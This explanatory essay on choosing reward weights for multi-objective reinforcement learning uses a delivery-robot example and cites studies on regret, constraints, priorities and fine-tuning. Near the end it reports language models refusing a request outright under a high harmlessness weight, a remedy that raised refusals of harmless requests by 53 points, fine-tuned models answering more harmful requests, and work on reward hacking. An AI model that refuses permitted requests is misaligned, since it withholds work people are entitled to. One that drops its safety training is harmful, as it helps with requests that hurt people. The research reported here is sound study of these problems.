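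Agreement between policies isn't enough to show that a recommendation is safe. In Lu and colleagues' study, the policies with both kinds of history network gave vasopressors to mildly ill patients five to seven times as often as doctors did. This was one of the clearest points of agreement between the policies, and Lu and colleagues regard it as harmful. All the policies learned from the same records, in which doctors rarely gave these drugs to such patients, so their estimates of the drugs' effects could all be wrong in the same way. The rules most worth taking to experts are probably those that the policies agree on and that have many similar decisions in the records.

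If small reward changes still produce qualitatively different policies, Zhao would see a specification problem. By that standard, the spread from 11.3% to 17.2% in Yu and Huang's estimates is a warning about the seven rewards and can't justify choosing the best one. When people dispute the weights, Zhao prefers to report the trade-off between the outcomes instead of a single weighted score.

The diagnosis needs a comparison with seed variation. In Lu and colleagues' study, changing only the seed substantially changed the treatment, and the long-term reward differed greatly from the short-term one. Their results show that the policy is unreliable, but the data and training may cause much of this, and a better reward wouldn't correct those. Differences between policies also don't always reflect a real dispute about values. The pain-only sedation reward left out death, so it isn't defensible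 as a complete objective, and its disagreement with the other policy is a reason to drop it from the candidates. Zhao's argument applies most directly when each reward is defensible and the policies differ more between rewards than between seeds.

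## Choosing a policy while the weights remain uncertain

The delivery robot's designers can't determine w from these comparisons. They know only that it lies between the operator's 0.2 and the pedestrian group's 0.5, so Fast is best at some defensible weights and Medium at others. They still have to decide which policy to deploy, if any.

The table gives each policy's score at both ends of the range. A policy's regret at a given weight is the gap between its score and the best score available at that weight. A policy's lowest score and largest regret always occur at an end of the range, because each policy's score is linear in w and the best available score is convex in w.

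| Policy | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.5 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Slow | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Stop-and-go | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

### Averaging over the weights

One rule is to put a probability distribution, called a prior, on w and pick the policy with the highest average score. Because each policy's score is linear in w, its average is the score at the average weight. If every value from 0.2 to 0.5 is equally likely, the average weight is 0.35 and Medium wins by 0.70 to 0.69. If w can only be 0.2 or 0.5, and 0.2 is twice as likely, the average weight is 0.3 and Fast wins by 0.72 to 0.70.

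Averaging makes sense when the designers have evidence about which weights are more plausible. Here they have two parties who disagree, and giving each party's weights a probability of one half is a decision about how much each party counts.

The meaning of "equally likely" also depends on how the designers write the weights. Suppose they fix the weight on clearance at 1 and let the weight on throughput range from 1 to 4, which covers the same trade-offs. If every value in that range is equally likely, Fast averages 2.55 and Medium 2.45, so the rule now picks Fast, even though the designers have learned nothing new.

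*Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) maximises the average return over a prior on the weights, but caps the loss at the nominal weight, the one the designers consider most likely. The method uses this objective to learn a model of the environment, then plans a new policy from that model for each weight. In a simulated cancer treatment task, it scored 11.0 instead of 12.4 at the nominal weight, but averaged 10.1 instead of 8.0 across the range. If the robot's nominal weight were 0.2 and the cap 0.05, the cap would rule out Medium, which loses 0.08 at that weight.

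### Lowest score and largest regret

Maximin avoids the prior by choosing the policy whose lowest score across the allowed weights is highest. Fast can fall to 0.60, while Medium never scores below 0.70, so maximin picks Medium.

Maximin compares scores computed under different weights, but those scores have no common zero. If the designers record deliveries missed instead of deliveries made, each policy's throughput score drops by 1. The policies keep the same order at any given weight, but Fast's lowest score is now −0.02 and Medium's is −0.10, so maximin picks Fast.

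Minimax regret compares policies only at the same weight. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it in three steps. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f, the discounted total of how often it takes each action in each state, and a reward function by a list r of the reward for each state and action. The expected return is then the product r·f. The regret of f under r is the loss compared with the best policy g for that reward:

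R(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f)

The maximum regret of f is its regret under the worst reward in the allowed set:

MR(f) = max over allowed r of R(f, r)

The minimax-regret policy is the f with the smallest maximum regret:

MMR = min over f of MR(f)

For the robot, f reduces to a policy's throughput and clearance, and r to the weights (1 − w, w). Medium has the smallest maximum regret of the four policies, 0.08, so whatever the true weight is, none of the other three would score more than 0.08 higher.

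Shifting the zero of an outcome changes every policy's score equally, so it does not affect regret, but changing the scale does. With the weight on clearance fixed at 1, the largest regret is 0.40 for Medium and 0.20 for Fast, which favours Fast. With the weight on throughput fixed at 1, the largest regret is 0.10 for Medium and 0.20 for Fast, which favours Medium. The designers should therefore measure regret in a unit whose value nobody disputes. Here the parties disagree about what clearance is worth, so throughput is the natural unit, and it favours Medium.

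### Choosing by lottery

The robot can lower its maximum regret further by choosing at random before each trip. If it uses Fast with probability p and Medium otherwise, its regret is 0.08·(1 − p) at w = 0.2 and 0.10·p at w = 0.5. These are equal at p = 4/9, where the maximum regret is 0.044.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in a different problem, whether to give people a treatment when hidden differences between them leave its effect known only within bounds. The minimax-regret rule randomises if the bounds straddle zero, but not if they have the same sign. When only fixed rules are acceptable, it gives the treatment if the two bounds add up to more than zero. Switching the robot from Fast to Medium changes the score by between −0.08 and +0.10, which add up to +0.02, so the fixed rule chooses Medium.

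Maximin can require choosing at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which the maximin policy takes a decision with probability one half. The robot would also need to randomize if Fast and Slow were its only options and w could be anything from 0 to 1. Either option alone could score as low as 0.3, while choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected score of 0.6 at every weight.

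It is less clear whether a lottery is acceptable when safety is at stake. The 0.044 is an average over trips, but any one pedestrian still meets a robot running either Fast or Medium. The true weight is also the same on every trip, so if it is 0.5, the robot keeps using the wrong policy on four trips in nine. The lottery protects the designers from being badly wrong overall, but the people on the Fast trips bear the added risk. If one of them were injured, the company would have to explain that it had chosen the faster policy at random.

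One argument for a lottery is that it spreads the risk without favouring one neighbourhood, and doctors also randomise patients in trials when nobody knows which treatment is better. But trial patients usually consent, whereas pedestrians haven't. A lottery between two routes that are equally safe for everyone seems harmless. When one option puts bystanders at greater risk, I expect most regulators to want a fixed choice, which under minimax regret is Medium. If the designers want some of Fast's throughput, it would be better to use Fast on empty pavements than on randomly chosen trips.

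### Computing a low-regret policy

Four policies can be compared with simple arithmetic, but a task with many states has far too many policies to list. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm instead builds a list of rewards, adding at each step the one that gives the current policy the largest regret. For the robot, the list might begin with w = 0.2, where Fast has no regret, so the algorithm chooses Fast. It then finds that Fast's regret is largest at w = 0.5, where it is 0.10, and adds that weight to the list. The mixture has the smallest maximum regret over the two weights, 0.044. No other weight gives the mixture a larger regret, so the algorithm stops.

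In larger problems, finding the worst reward takes the most time. It requires an optimisation with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, and Regan and Boutilier found that exact computation was feasible only for small problems. Relaxing those variables kept the average error well under 10%. Maximin takes much less computation because it needs only a pair of linear programs. Regret can't be computed one time step at a time, because the worst case could then use a different reward at each step.

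That obstacle disappears when the decisions are independent. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies minimax regret to language models trained on rewards learned from human judgements. If the reward can be wrong in a different way for each prompt, the worst-case regret splits into one small problem per prompt. For tasks with many steps, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists minimax regret as a promising next step and names estimating visitation frequencies as the main difficulty.

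Another way to reduce the computation is to search only among the nondominated policies, since a minimax-regret policy never needs to use any other (Oh and Kim, 2011, *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*). Each nondominated policy is best in one region of the reward space, and their algorithm crosses from region to region until it has visited them all. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of free parameters in the reward. In random problems with 64 states, there were about 1,250 nondominated policies with three parameters and about 10,700 with four. An approximate version of the algorithm got within 1% of the minimax regret in 32.5 seconds, using only about 840 of the 10,700 policies.

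Designers who have already run a weight sweep can skip most of this. They score every trained policy at the corners of the allowed region and subtract each score from the best score at that corner. A policy's largest gap is its maximum regret. They need good policies from the middle of the region as well as from the corners. If the robot's range ran from 0.2 to 0.8, Fast and Slow would be best at the two ends, and the best mixture of them would have a maximum regret of 0.18. Medium would be best at neither end, but its maximum regret would be only 0.08.

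The figures hold only for the policies compared. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of policies doesn't generally carry over to another. If a software update produced a robot that scored 0.8 on both outcomes, Medium's maximum regret would rise from 0.08 to 0.10 even though Medium hadn't changed.

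### Keeping several policies for a person to choose from

The designers can narrow the list of policies and leave the final choice to someone else. Medium beats Slow and Stop-and-go at every weight from 0.2 to 0.5, so they can drop those two and present Fast and Medium with their outcomes. Lizotte and Laber's lists of acceptable schizophrenia drugs work this way, which suits that setting because the patient who chooses also lives with the symptoms and side effects. The robot's operator would gain from the extra deliveries while pedestrians would experience the closer passes, so a public body such as the city council would be a better choice to make the decision.

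Each additional policy costs money because it needs its own testing and approval. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, asked how many policies are worth preparing when the uncertainty is resolved shortly before use. Their example is a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and learns the real one on arrival. Finding the best set is computationally hard even for a set of one fixed policy. In all six kinds of test problem, going from one policy to two reduced regret more than any later addition, and in two of the six it removed regret entirely.

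For the robot, preparing both Fast and Medium also cuts the maximum regret from 0.08 to zero, provided someone chooses a value for w before the robot goes out. Different districts could choose different values. If nobody will ever choose one, someone still has to pick between the two policies without it.

### Limits in place of weights

Instead of asking what clearance is worth, the designers can ask how much clearance the robot must keep, and then maximise throughput subject to that limit:

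maximise J(throughput) subject to J(clearance) ≥ c

A learning algorithm usually handles this by turning the limit back into a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. It maximises

J(throughput) + λ·(J(clearance) − c)

and adjusts λ as training goes on. While clearance is below c, λ rises. When clearance is above c, λ falls, though never below zero. The designers choose c, and training finds the weight that goes with it.

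Suppose c = 0.6 and the robot may mix policies. Using Medium on three of every four trips and Fast on the other gives a clearance of 0.6 and a throughput of 0.75. Moving from Fast to Medium lowers throughput by 0.2 and raises clearance by 0.4, so λ settles at 0.5. In the earlier notation this is the breakpoint w = 1/3, where a run with a fixed weight could produce either policy. In a run with the limit, the limit sets a target clearance of 0.6. If the robot has to use a single policy, any limit above 0.3 and up to 0.7, including this one, gives Medium.

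The multiplier λ also measures the throughput lost for each unit of clearance gained under a limit. A limit of 0.8 would push the robot towards Slow and give up 2 units of throughput for each unit of clearance, while even the pedestrians' group would give up only 1. A limit that looked modest would therefore be stricter than any group wanted, so the designers should compare λ with the range of defensible weights before accepting the limit.

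Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal past five obstacles, with a required safety level of 0.999 for each. The multipliers settled at values from 1.128, for a round obstacle that was easy to avoid, to 2.835, for a rectangle close to the goal. Paternain and colleagues then trained agents with the same fixed weight for every obstacle. The agent trained with a weight of 1.128 missed the required safety level, while the one trained with 2.835 was safe but earned less reward than the agent trained with limits.

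This is good evidence that a suitable weight is hard to guess, even in a simple task. It doesn't rule out fixed weights, since the comparison gave all five obstacles the same weight. Paternain and colleagues prove that limits and weights give the same set of trade-offs if rewards are bounded, some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare, and the policy can take any form. They have no simple way to convert between limits and weights.

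A weight that works in one place may also fail in another. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) controlled heating and cooling in simulated buildings, requiring indoor comfort while minimizing energy and carbon. On the 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight did 0.2% better than a hard limit. On 48 new buildings, the same weight did 3.9% worse than the limit, which needed no retuning. In Phoenix it did 11.6% worse, because keeping people comfortable takes more energy and carbon in some buildings and climates than in others.

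Chen and colleagues also show that a limit can be the wrong choice. The benchmark valued comfort at about four times what it cost to provide. When they rescored the same runs with comfort worth a hundredth of its original value, a penalty beat the limit by 28%, because meeting the comfort requirement in full was no longer worth the energy. A limit makes sense for harms that almost everyone would give up other things to avoid, and a penalty makes sense for outcomes that people are willing to trade.

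Adjusting a weight can also give little control during training. In a task with a penalty for entering lava, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when the rewards were simply added together, the smallest weight tested, 0.01, already cut visits to lava almost to the minimum. Sweeping the weight up to 1 therefore gave little control over how often the agent entered lava. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, adds that a run with a fixed penalty can end in violation of what the designers wanted, with no stated limit to check it against. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the reward to zero and writes a robot's whole task as constraints.

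Somebody has to pick the limit c too, but I think it is mostly true that people can defend a limit more easily than a weight. A council can compare "no more than one very close pass in a thousand trips" with what human couriers do, and an inspector can count the passes, but nobody can observe whether w should have been 0.35. Sharma and colleagues and Paternain and colleagues both say that a limit is easier to specify than a weight, though neither group tested this on practitioners.

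Setting a limit removes only some of the uncertainty. The robot's limit applies to clearance, so it protects people only to the extent that clearance tracks injuries. Training also earns no reward for making the robot safer than the limit requires, so it tends to produce a policy close to the limit. The designers should vary c as they would a weight.

Designers also need to say what the limit applies to, because an average over all steps can hide a few terrible trips. Paternain and colleagues show how to tighten the limit on the average so that it covers whole runs. To keep the risk of any unsafe step in a run of T steps to at most δ, it is enough to keep the average share of unsafe steps to at most δ/T. If a ten-minute trip has 6,000 steps and the designers accept a 1% chance of any unsafe step, an average of at most 1 unsafe step in 600,000 is enough.

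Training with a limit doesn't guarantee that the policy respects it. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) attributes some violations during learning to multipliers that react late, and reports that a four-legged robot trained with another constrained method still broke its limits about 300 times in 1,000 episodes. In Chen and colleagues' tests of learned controllers, the one with an adjusting multiplier ended with the lowest overall loss, while the one with a fixed penalty never learned to keep the buildings comfortable. A third, which replaced each unsafe action with the nearest one that a model predicted to be safe, kept them comfortable from the start but wasted more and more energy late in training. Each controller had only two long runs, so the ranking could change.

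### Strict priorities

A stricter alternative is to rank the outcomes and never give up a higher-ranked one to improve a lower-ranked one. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, tried this on a simulated delivery robot making 60 trips through a residential town. The top priority was to avoid steps the robot couldn't climb, and the next was to stay off lawns. Their method leaves the trained navigation policy unchanged and nudges each of its 16 candidate paths off the grass, but only in directions that don't make the terrain worse. It then keeps the paths with nearly the best terrain, narrows those to the ones with nearly the least lawn, and finally picks the ones that make the most progress.

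For comparison, they steered the same policy with a weighted sum of the two costs. They tried 12 settings on seven of the trips and ran the best three on all 60.

| Result per 60 trips | Unsteered | Weighted sum, best three settings | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed | 44.3 | 49.7–51.0 | 56.0 |
| Failures at a step too high to climb | 12.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 2.0 |
| Lawn driven over, average per trip | 9.24 m | 6.34–6.84 m | 2.60 m |
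| Distance driven, average per trip | 27.2 m | 27.4–27.7 m | 36.9 m |

The figures are averages over three repeats. Jia and How attribute the gap to the lengths of the trips. A long route can add far more lawn cost than a short one, so a weight that gives terrain priority on one trip may let the lawn outweigh it on another. On robot-arm tasks, where the costs stay on a similar scale, a well-tuned weighted sum did just as well as the priority method, but the priority method was easier to tune. In an obstacle task, the priority method succeeded every time with any setting from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum did so at only one of the weights tested.

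The trade-off was about 9 metres of extra driving per trip, an increase of a third. On a real pavement, that means more time among pedestrians, which neither cost in the study measured.

Strict priority can also go badly wrong when more of the top outcome always counts as better. If clearance outranks throughput, the delivery robot should use Slow, and a robot that stays in the depot would do better still. Jia and How avoid this by treating candidates within a set tolerance of the best as equal. With a tolerance of 0.2 on clearance, Medium and Slow both pass and Medium wins on throughput, but with 0.1 only Slow passes. The tolerance works much like a limit, and someone has to defend it too. Priorities fit best where a policy can fully satisfy the top requirement, such as not driving at a kerb the robot can't climb.

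### Not deploying

Staying in the depot is also a policy. If it scores 0 on throughput and 1 on clearance, its total is w, which is the best score only if w is above 0.75. Averaging, maximin and minimax regret will therefore all recommend sending the robot out, whatever the designers believe about w within their range. That result deserves little trust, because the operator and the pedestrians' group said what they would give up for slightly more clearance with the robot already on the street, and nobody asked them whether it should be there.

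Deciding whether to deploy the robot requires evidence about absolute risk, which the designers lack. They can still set limits in advance and keep the robot out of service if no policy meets them. Chen and colleagues needed a fallback for the same situation in a building. Because a building always has some temperature, they chose to get as close to the comfort requirement as possible and only then save energy. The robot's fallback can be to stay put, because a parcel can wait.

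The designers should also compare the robot with what would happen without it. Suppose couriers on foot would carry the parcels instead, scoring 0.6 on throughput and 0.8 on clearance. Their total would be 0.64 at w = 0.2 and 0.70 at w = 0.5. Medium scores 0.70 at both weights, so the operator gains a little from the robot and the pedestrians' group gains nothing. There is also a long record of injury data for couriers and none for Medium, so the group could reasonably ask for injury data on Medium first, perhaps from a trial on a few quiet streets.

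## Using the results to direct data collection and fine-tuning

The breakpoints help the designers decide which data collection is worth paying for, such as a trial on quiet streets or a survey of what people would give up for more clearance. The delivery robot's best policy changes at w = 1/3 and w = 2/3, but only 1/3 lies inside the defensible range of 0.2 to 0.5. The designers therefore only need to find out whether the weight is above or below 1/3.

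Suppose a team can ask whoever has the authority to set the weight w one yes-or-no question. If they ask whether w is at least 1/3, Medium is the best policy after a yes and Fast is the best after a no, so either answer eliminates regret. If they ask whether w is at least 0.45, a no means w could still be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.45. Fast could then lose up to 0.07 and Medium up to 0.08, so choosing Fast reduces the worst-case regret only from 0.08 to 0.07.

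Asking whether w is at least 1/3 amounts to asking whether someone prefers Medium to Fast. The operator and the pedestrians' group disagree about that, so surveying either of them more carefully won't settle the question. Somebody, such as the city council, has to decide whose preference to use.

Some measurements also matter more than others. If Fast's true clearance could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, its breakpoint with Medium could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.40, so a weight of 0.35 could fall on either side. Slow's clearance matters much less, because even a perfect score of 1 would give Slow only 0.65 at w = 0.5, behind Medium's 0.70.

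| Uncertain quantity | Can it change the choice? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which side of 1/3 the weight is on | Yes | Get a decision |
| Fast's clearance | Yes, by moving the breakpoint | Measure it |
| Slow's clearance | No | Leave it |
| How well clearance tracks injuries | Yes, by changing what w should be | Collect harm data |

Settling one weight can make another irrelevant. When the designers added a smoothness term and fixed the throughput weight at 1, Medium beat Fast whenever twice the clearance weight plus the smoothness weight exceeded 1. If the council says that clearance counts more than half as much as throughput, Medium wins for every smoothness weight up to 0.3, the highest they tested, so the council doesn't need to agree on a smoothness weight.

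### Choosing which questions to ask

With two outcomes, the designers can find the right question by hand. For problems with many uncertain rewards, Regan and Boutilier automated the search. Their method starts with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each state-action pair. The designers then ask a person whether a particular reward is at least b, the midpoint between its bounds, and either answer halves the gap between the bounds. A person who finds the number hard to judge can instead compare getting the outcome for certain with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability b and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the outcome is worth at least b when the person likes it at least as much as the gamble.

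The simplest rule is to ask next about the reward with the widest gap. Regan and Boutilier's better rule multiplies each gap by how often a policy visits that state-action pair, then picks the largest product. It does this for both the current minimax-regret policy and the rival policy that would beat it by the most. For example, the robot's designers might be unsure by 10 points about blocking a dropped kerb, which happens once in 100 trips, and by 1 point about a close pass, which happens five times a trip. The products are 0.1 and 5, so they should ask about close passes first.

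Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, which makes 50 unknown rewards. The frequency-weighted rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, it had left 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards. The widest-gap rule left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, because some of its questions were about rewards that no good policy would collect.

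Another test used a small problem with 900 state-action pairs, in which a controller divides computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. When the same rule for choosing questions used a maximin policy instead, its questions covered 68%.

Regret can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. Once the largest possible loss is too small to matter, further questions have little value, even if the weights are still imprecise. The robot's designers could agree in advance to stop when the maximum regret is worth less than, say, 0.02 of throughput.

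The answers in these experiments came from a known true reward, so they were always consistent. People give inconsistent answers, and they may also repeat the scoring mistake that many of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study made. Rare harms cause a more serious problem. If a simulator contains no collisions, the visit frequency of a collision is zero, and multiplying it by the gap gives zero, however wide the gap is. The rule would therefore never select a question about the most important weight in the reward. Designers should add questions about rare, serious harms to the list themselves.

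Shi and Knox narrow down the weights directly, before anyone has trained a policy. They describe two hypothetical outcomes and ask which is better. With a linear reward, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. They place the plane through the centre of the remaining region, so each answer removes about half of it. For the robot, the centre of the range is 0.35, and at that weight 0.1 of clearance is worth about 0.054 of throughput. The designers could therefore compare two trips, one with 0.1 more clearance and the other with 0.054 more throughput. Five such questions would narrow the range from 0.3 wide to about 0.01.

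The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes, and greater precision requires only a few more questions. Because the trips are invented, the designers can round the figures and keep the comparison realistic. For example, they might compare a 20-minute delivery with one close pass to a 17-minute delivery with three close passes.

Every question splits the remaining region of weights, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it means that one careless answer can permanently exclude the right weights, and no later answer will reveal the mistake. Repeating a few questions in different words would be an easy way to check for this. The method also keeps narrowing the region whether or not any policy depends on the result. It has mathematical guarantees but has not yet been tested in experiments. A sensible approach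 is to use it while the region is large, train a few policies, and then ask only about the breakpoints.

### Choosing what to label

Sometimes people can't state a weight but can score individual situations, though only a limited number of them. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied which situations to score. They took records with no rewards, used a selection rule to pick a limited number of states to label, set every unlabelled reward to zero or to the lowest possible value, and trained a policy on the resulting data.

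No rule for choosing which states to label was best in every task. In a task with two rooms, labelling 30% of the states in proportion to how often they appeared in the records gave an average score of 0.1 out of 1, while choosing states at random gave 0.5. The states connecting the rooms are crucial but rarely appear in the records. In a task beside a cliff, random labelling did worse, averaging about −1,275 compared with −462 for labelling by frequency in the records. Labelling the states that the newly trained policy visited, and updating the choice after each label, did best at −93.

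Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best sets of states to label. These sets included traps and other penalised states even when the labelling budget was tiny. When unlabelled states default to zero reward, an unlabelled trap looks as harmless as empty floor. The robot's designers should therefore have people score blind corners, school gates and blocked kerbs before ordinary stretches of pavement. The search relied on measuring each policy's true return, which designers without safety data can't do.

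Wang's bound implies that the designers need little extra data on how pedestrians move if they collect it before anyone settles the weights. But if they may later add an outcome they haven't thought of, the guarantee has to cover every possible reward, and a hundred-state problem could need up to 100 times as much data. This is another reason to finish the list of outcomes early.

### Where to start and how to change the weights

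Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing policy, usually with new data or changed weights. Suppose the council chooses w = 0.4 and asks for a new penalty on very close passes. The designers should probably start from the policy that already scores best under the new objective, because it needs the least change. Here, that policy is likely to be Medium.

Two policies with equal scores can respond very differently to further training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a way to train language models so that their safety scores fall less when someone later fine-tunes them on something else. The researchers trained models for safety, continued training them on ordinary instructions, and plotted the safety score against the models' distance from their starting point. A designer can run a similar test by briefly fine-tuning each candidate policy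 on an unrelated task and tracking its clearance to see which one loses its safe behaviour fastest.

The next decision is how to reach the new weights. The table assumes ten weight settings and three outcomes, following a comparison in *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Models to train | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train at each setting | 10 | Cost |
| Train one model per outcome, then merge them | 3 | The merged model does badly on every outcome |
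| Train one model that receives the weights as input | 1 | The model ignores some of the weights |

Merging averages the networks' parameters, giving more weight to the model whose outcome matters more. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that when the specialised models differ a lot, the merged model can be poor at everything. For the robot, averaging the networks behind Fast and Slow wouldn't necessarily produce anything like Medium, and it isn't the same as choosing Fast or Slow at random before each trip.

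The method of He and colleagues gives a single language model the weights at the start of each prompt and penalises the model when its scores on the outcomes differ from those weights. A weight of 0.8 on an outcome therefore becomes partly a target score of 0.8. This makes the model easier to steer, but the weight is no longer a simple exchange rate, so designers can't use an exchange rate given by stakeholders as the weight.

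Ordinary weighted sums also depend on each outcome's units. In *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) avoid this by computing a separate improved policy for each outcome and fitting one policy to the weighted mixture. Under some conditions, the scale of the scores then no longer affects the result. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) replaces the weights on all but one objective with adjustable limits, which suits a council that has set a limit.

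If the designers have comparisons instead of scores, they can learn the reward from them. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) collect judgements that one stretch of behaviour is better than another under given weights. They fit a reward with a separate score for each outcome, then train a weight-conditioned policy on it. In an energy-management task and a motorway-driving task, this policy did better than one trained on the true reward. The learned reward was most likely easier to learn from, since it can't be more accurate than the true one. The designers still need separate evidence about which weights to use.

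### How far to move in one step

A common way to limit a training step is to charge the new policy for differing from the current one. In the version that Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe, each step maximises

average value of the new policy − η · KL(new policy, current policy)

KL divergence measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ, and η sets the price of changing. The solution multiplies the current probability of each action a by a factor that grows with its value Q(a):

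new(a) ∝ current(a) · exp(Q(a)/η)

Suppose the robot currently passes close to a pedestrian half the time and slows down the other half, and slowing down is worth 1 point more under the new weights. The next policy slows down 55% of the time with η = 5, 73% with η = 1, and 98% with η = 0.25. An action that the current policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is, so if Fast never stops for a wheelchair user, repeating this step won't make it start.

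Small steps add up. If the values stay the same, three steps at η = 1 take the robot from slowing down half the time to slowing down 95% of the time. The designers should therefore limit how far each new policy moves from the one the council approved, as well as from the previous step. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show how to do this by treating closeness to an earlier policy as an objective with its own weight.

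Neither the KL penalty nor the limit on weight changes directly limits harm. The penalty is an average over the situations the policy meets, so a dangerous change in a rare situation adds almost nothing to it. Near a breakpoint, even a small change in the weights can switch the robot to a different behaviour. After each step, the designers should re-run a fixed set of dangerous situations and compare the robot's behaviour with the approved version's.

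### A worked case: helpful and harmless language models

Developers of language models face the same choice on a larger scale. The model is the policy, a prompt is the state and a response is the action. Developers want responses to be helpful and harmless, but these aims sometimes conflict. In a pair of examples from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), the model flatly refused a request for sexually explicit fiction under a harmlessness weight of 0.8. At 0.5, it still declined but offered to help write a romantic scene instead.

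Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, looked for a quick way to predict which weights matter. For each pair of objectives, they counted how often ranking two responses to the same prompt by each objective gave different results. Rankings by helpfulness and correctness differed on 2.7% of response pairs, and training improved both objectives at every weight tested. Rankings by helpfulness and brevity differed on 77%, and improving one worsened the other. This evidence suggests that a developer could skip tuning the weight between helpfulness and correctness and focus on brevity.

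The method failed on a second dataset, whose ratings came from GPT-4. The disagreement rates were below 20%, yet every model got worse on the second objective at every weight. Much of the apparent conflict between these two compatible objectives came from how the automated scorer rated the models' writing style. Some models produced answers of up to about 970 words, and more than 95% of their responses repeated a sequence of four words. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a setting that discourages repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15.

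They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness and tested shortcuts for the weightings in between. The table shows how far each shortcut's scores were from those of a model trained directly at the target weighting, so smaller numbers are better.

| Shortcut | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use the nearest of six trained models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
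| Use the nearest of three trained models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merge the two neighbouring models | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Merging halved the harmlessness gap but did badly on helpfulness when the target put 0.9 of the weight on helpfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training a model directly whenever its exact behaviour matters, which surely includes any weight near a safety limit. They used one seed for each model, so some of these gaps may be no larger than the difference between two runs at the same weight.

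OpenAI changed the form of the reward instead of its weights. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah, et al., 2025) describes a training method, used for GPT-5, that scores each response from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on safety and multiplies the two scores. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, while a refusal that suggests safer alternatives scores 0.3 on helpfulness and 1 on safety. Under a weighted sum, the dangerous answer scores higher once helpfulness has more than about 59% of the weight. Under multiplication, the dangerous answer scores 0 and the refusal scores 0.3.

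Using the product removes the need to choose a weight, but the preferred response now depends on how the safety scorer treats borderline cases. A fully helpful, slightly unsafe answer beats the refusal if its safety score is 0.5 but loses if it is 0.25. The breakpoint is now a safety score of 0.3, so the developers should vary the scoring scale as they would a weight.

Yuan and colleagues compared this reward with training that taught models when to refuse, keeping everything else the same, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. This is good evidence for the method, though the researchers measured harm only by whether a response broke OpenAI's written policy,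 not by what anyone did with it.

### Losing safe behaviour that earlier training taught

Further training can undo earlier safety training even when the new data are harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats this as a general property of fine-tuning.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned the language models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. On average, both models complied with more harmful requests afterward, and the size of the increase depended heavily on which task came last.

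They then tried two remedies, both using the same 500 extra examples alongside 5,000 task examples. One trained the model on the correct responses to those examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests. The other kept the model's predictions on them close to the original model's. Each remedy had its own loss term, which they switched on or off, so the design is a small weight sweep with no intermediate values.

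| Remedy (Mistral, compared with the original model) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the correct responses | 51.1 points lower | 53.4 points higher |
| Stay close to the original predictions | 5.4 points lower | 5.1 points higher |

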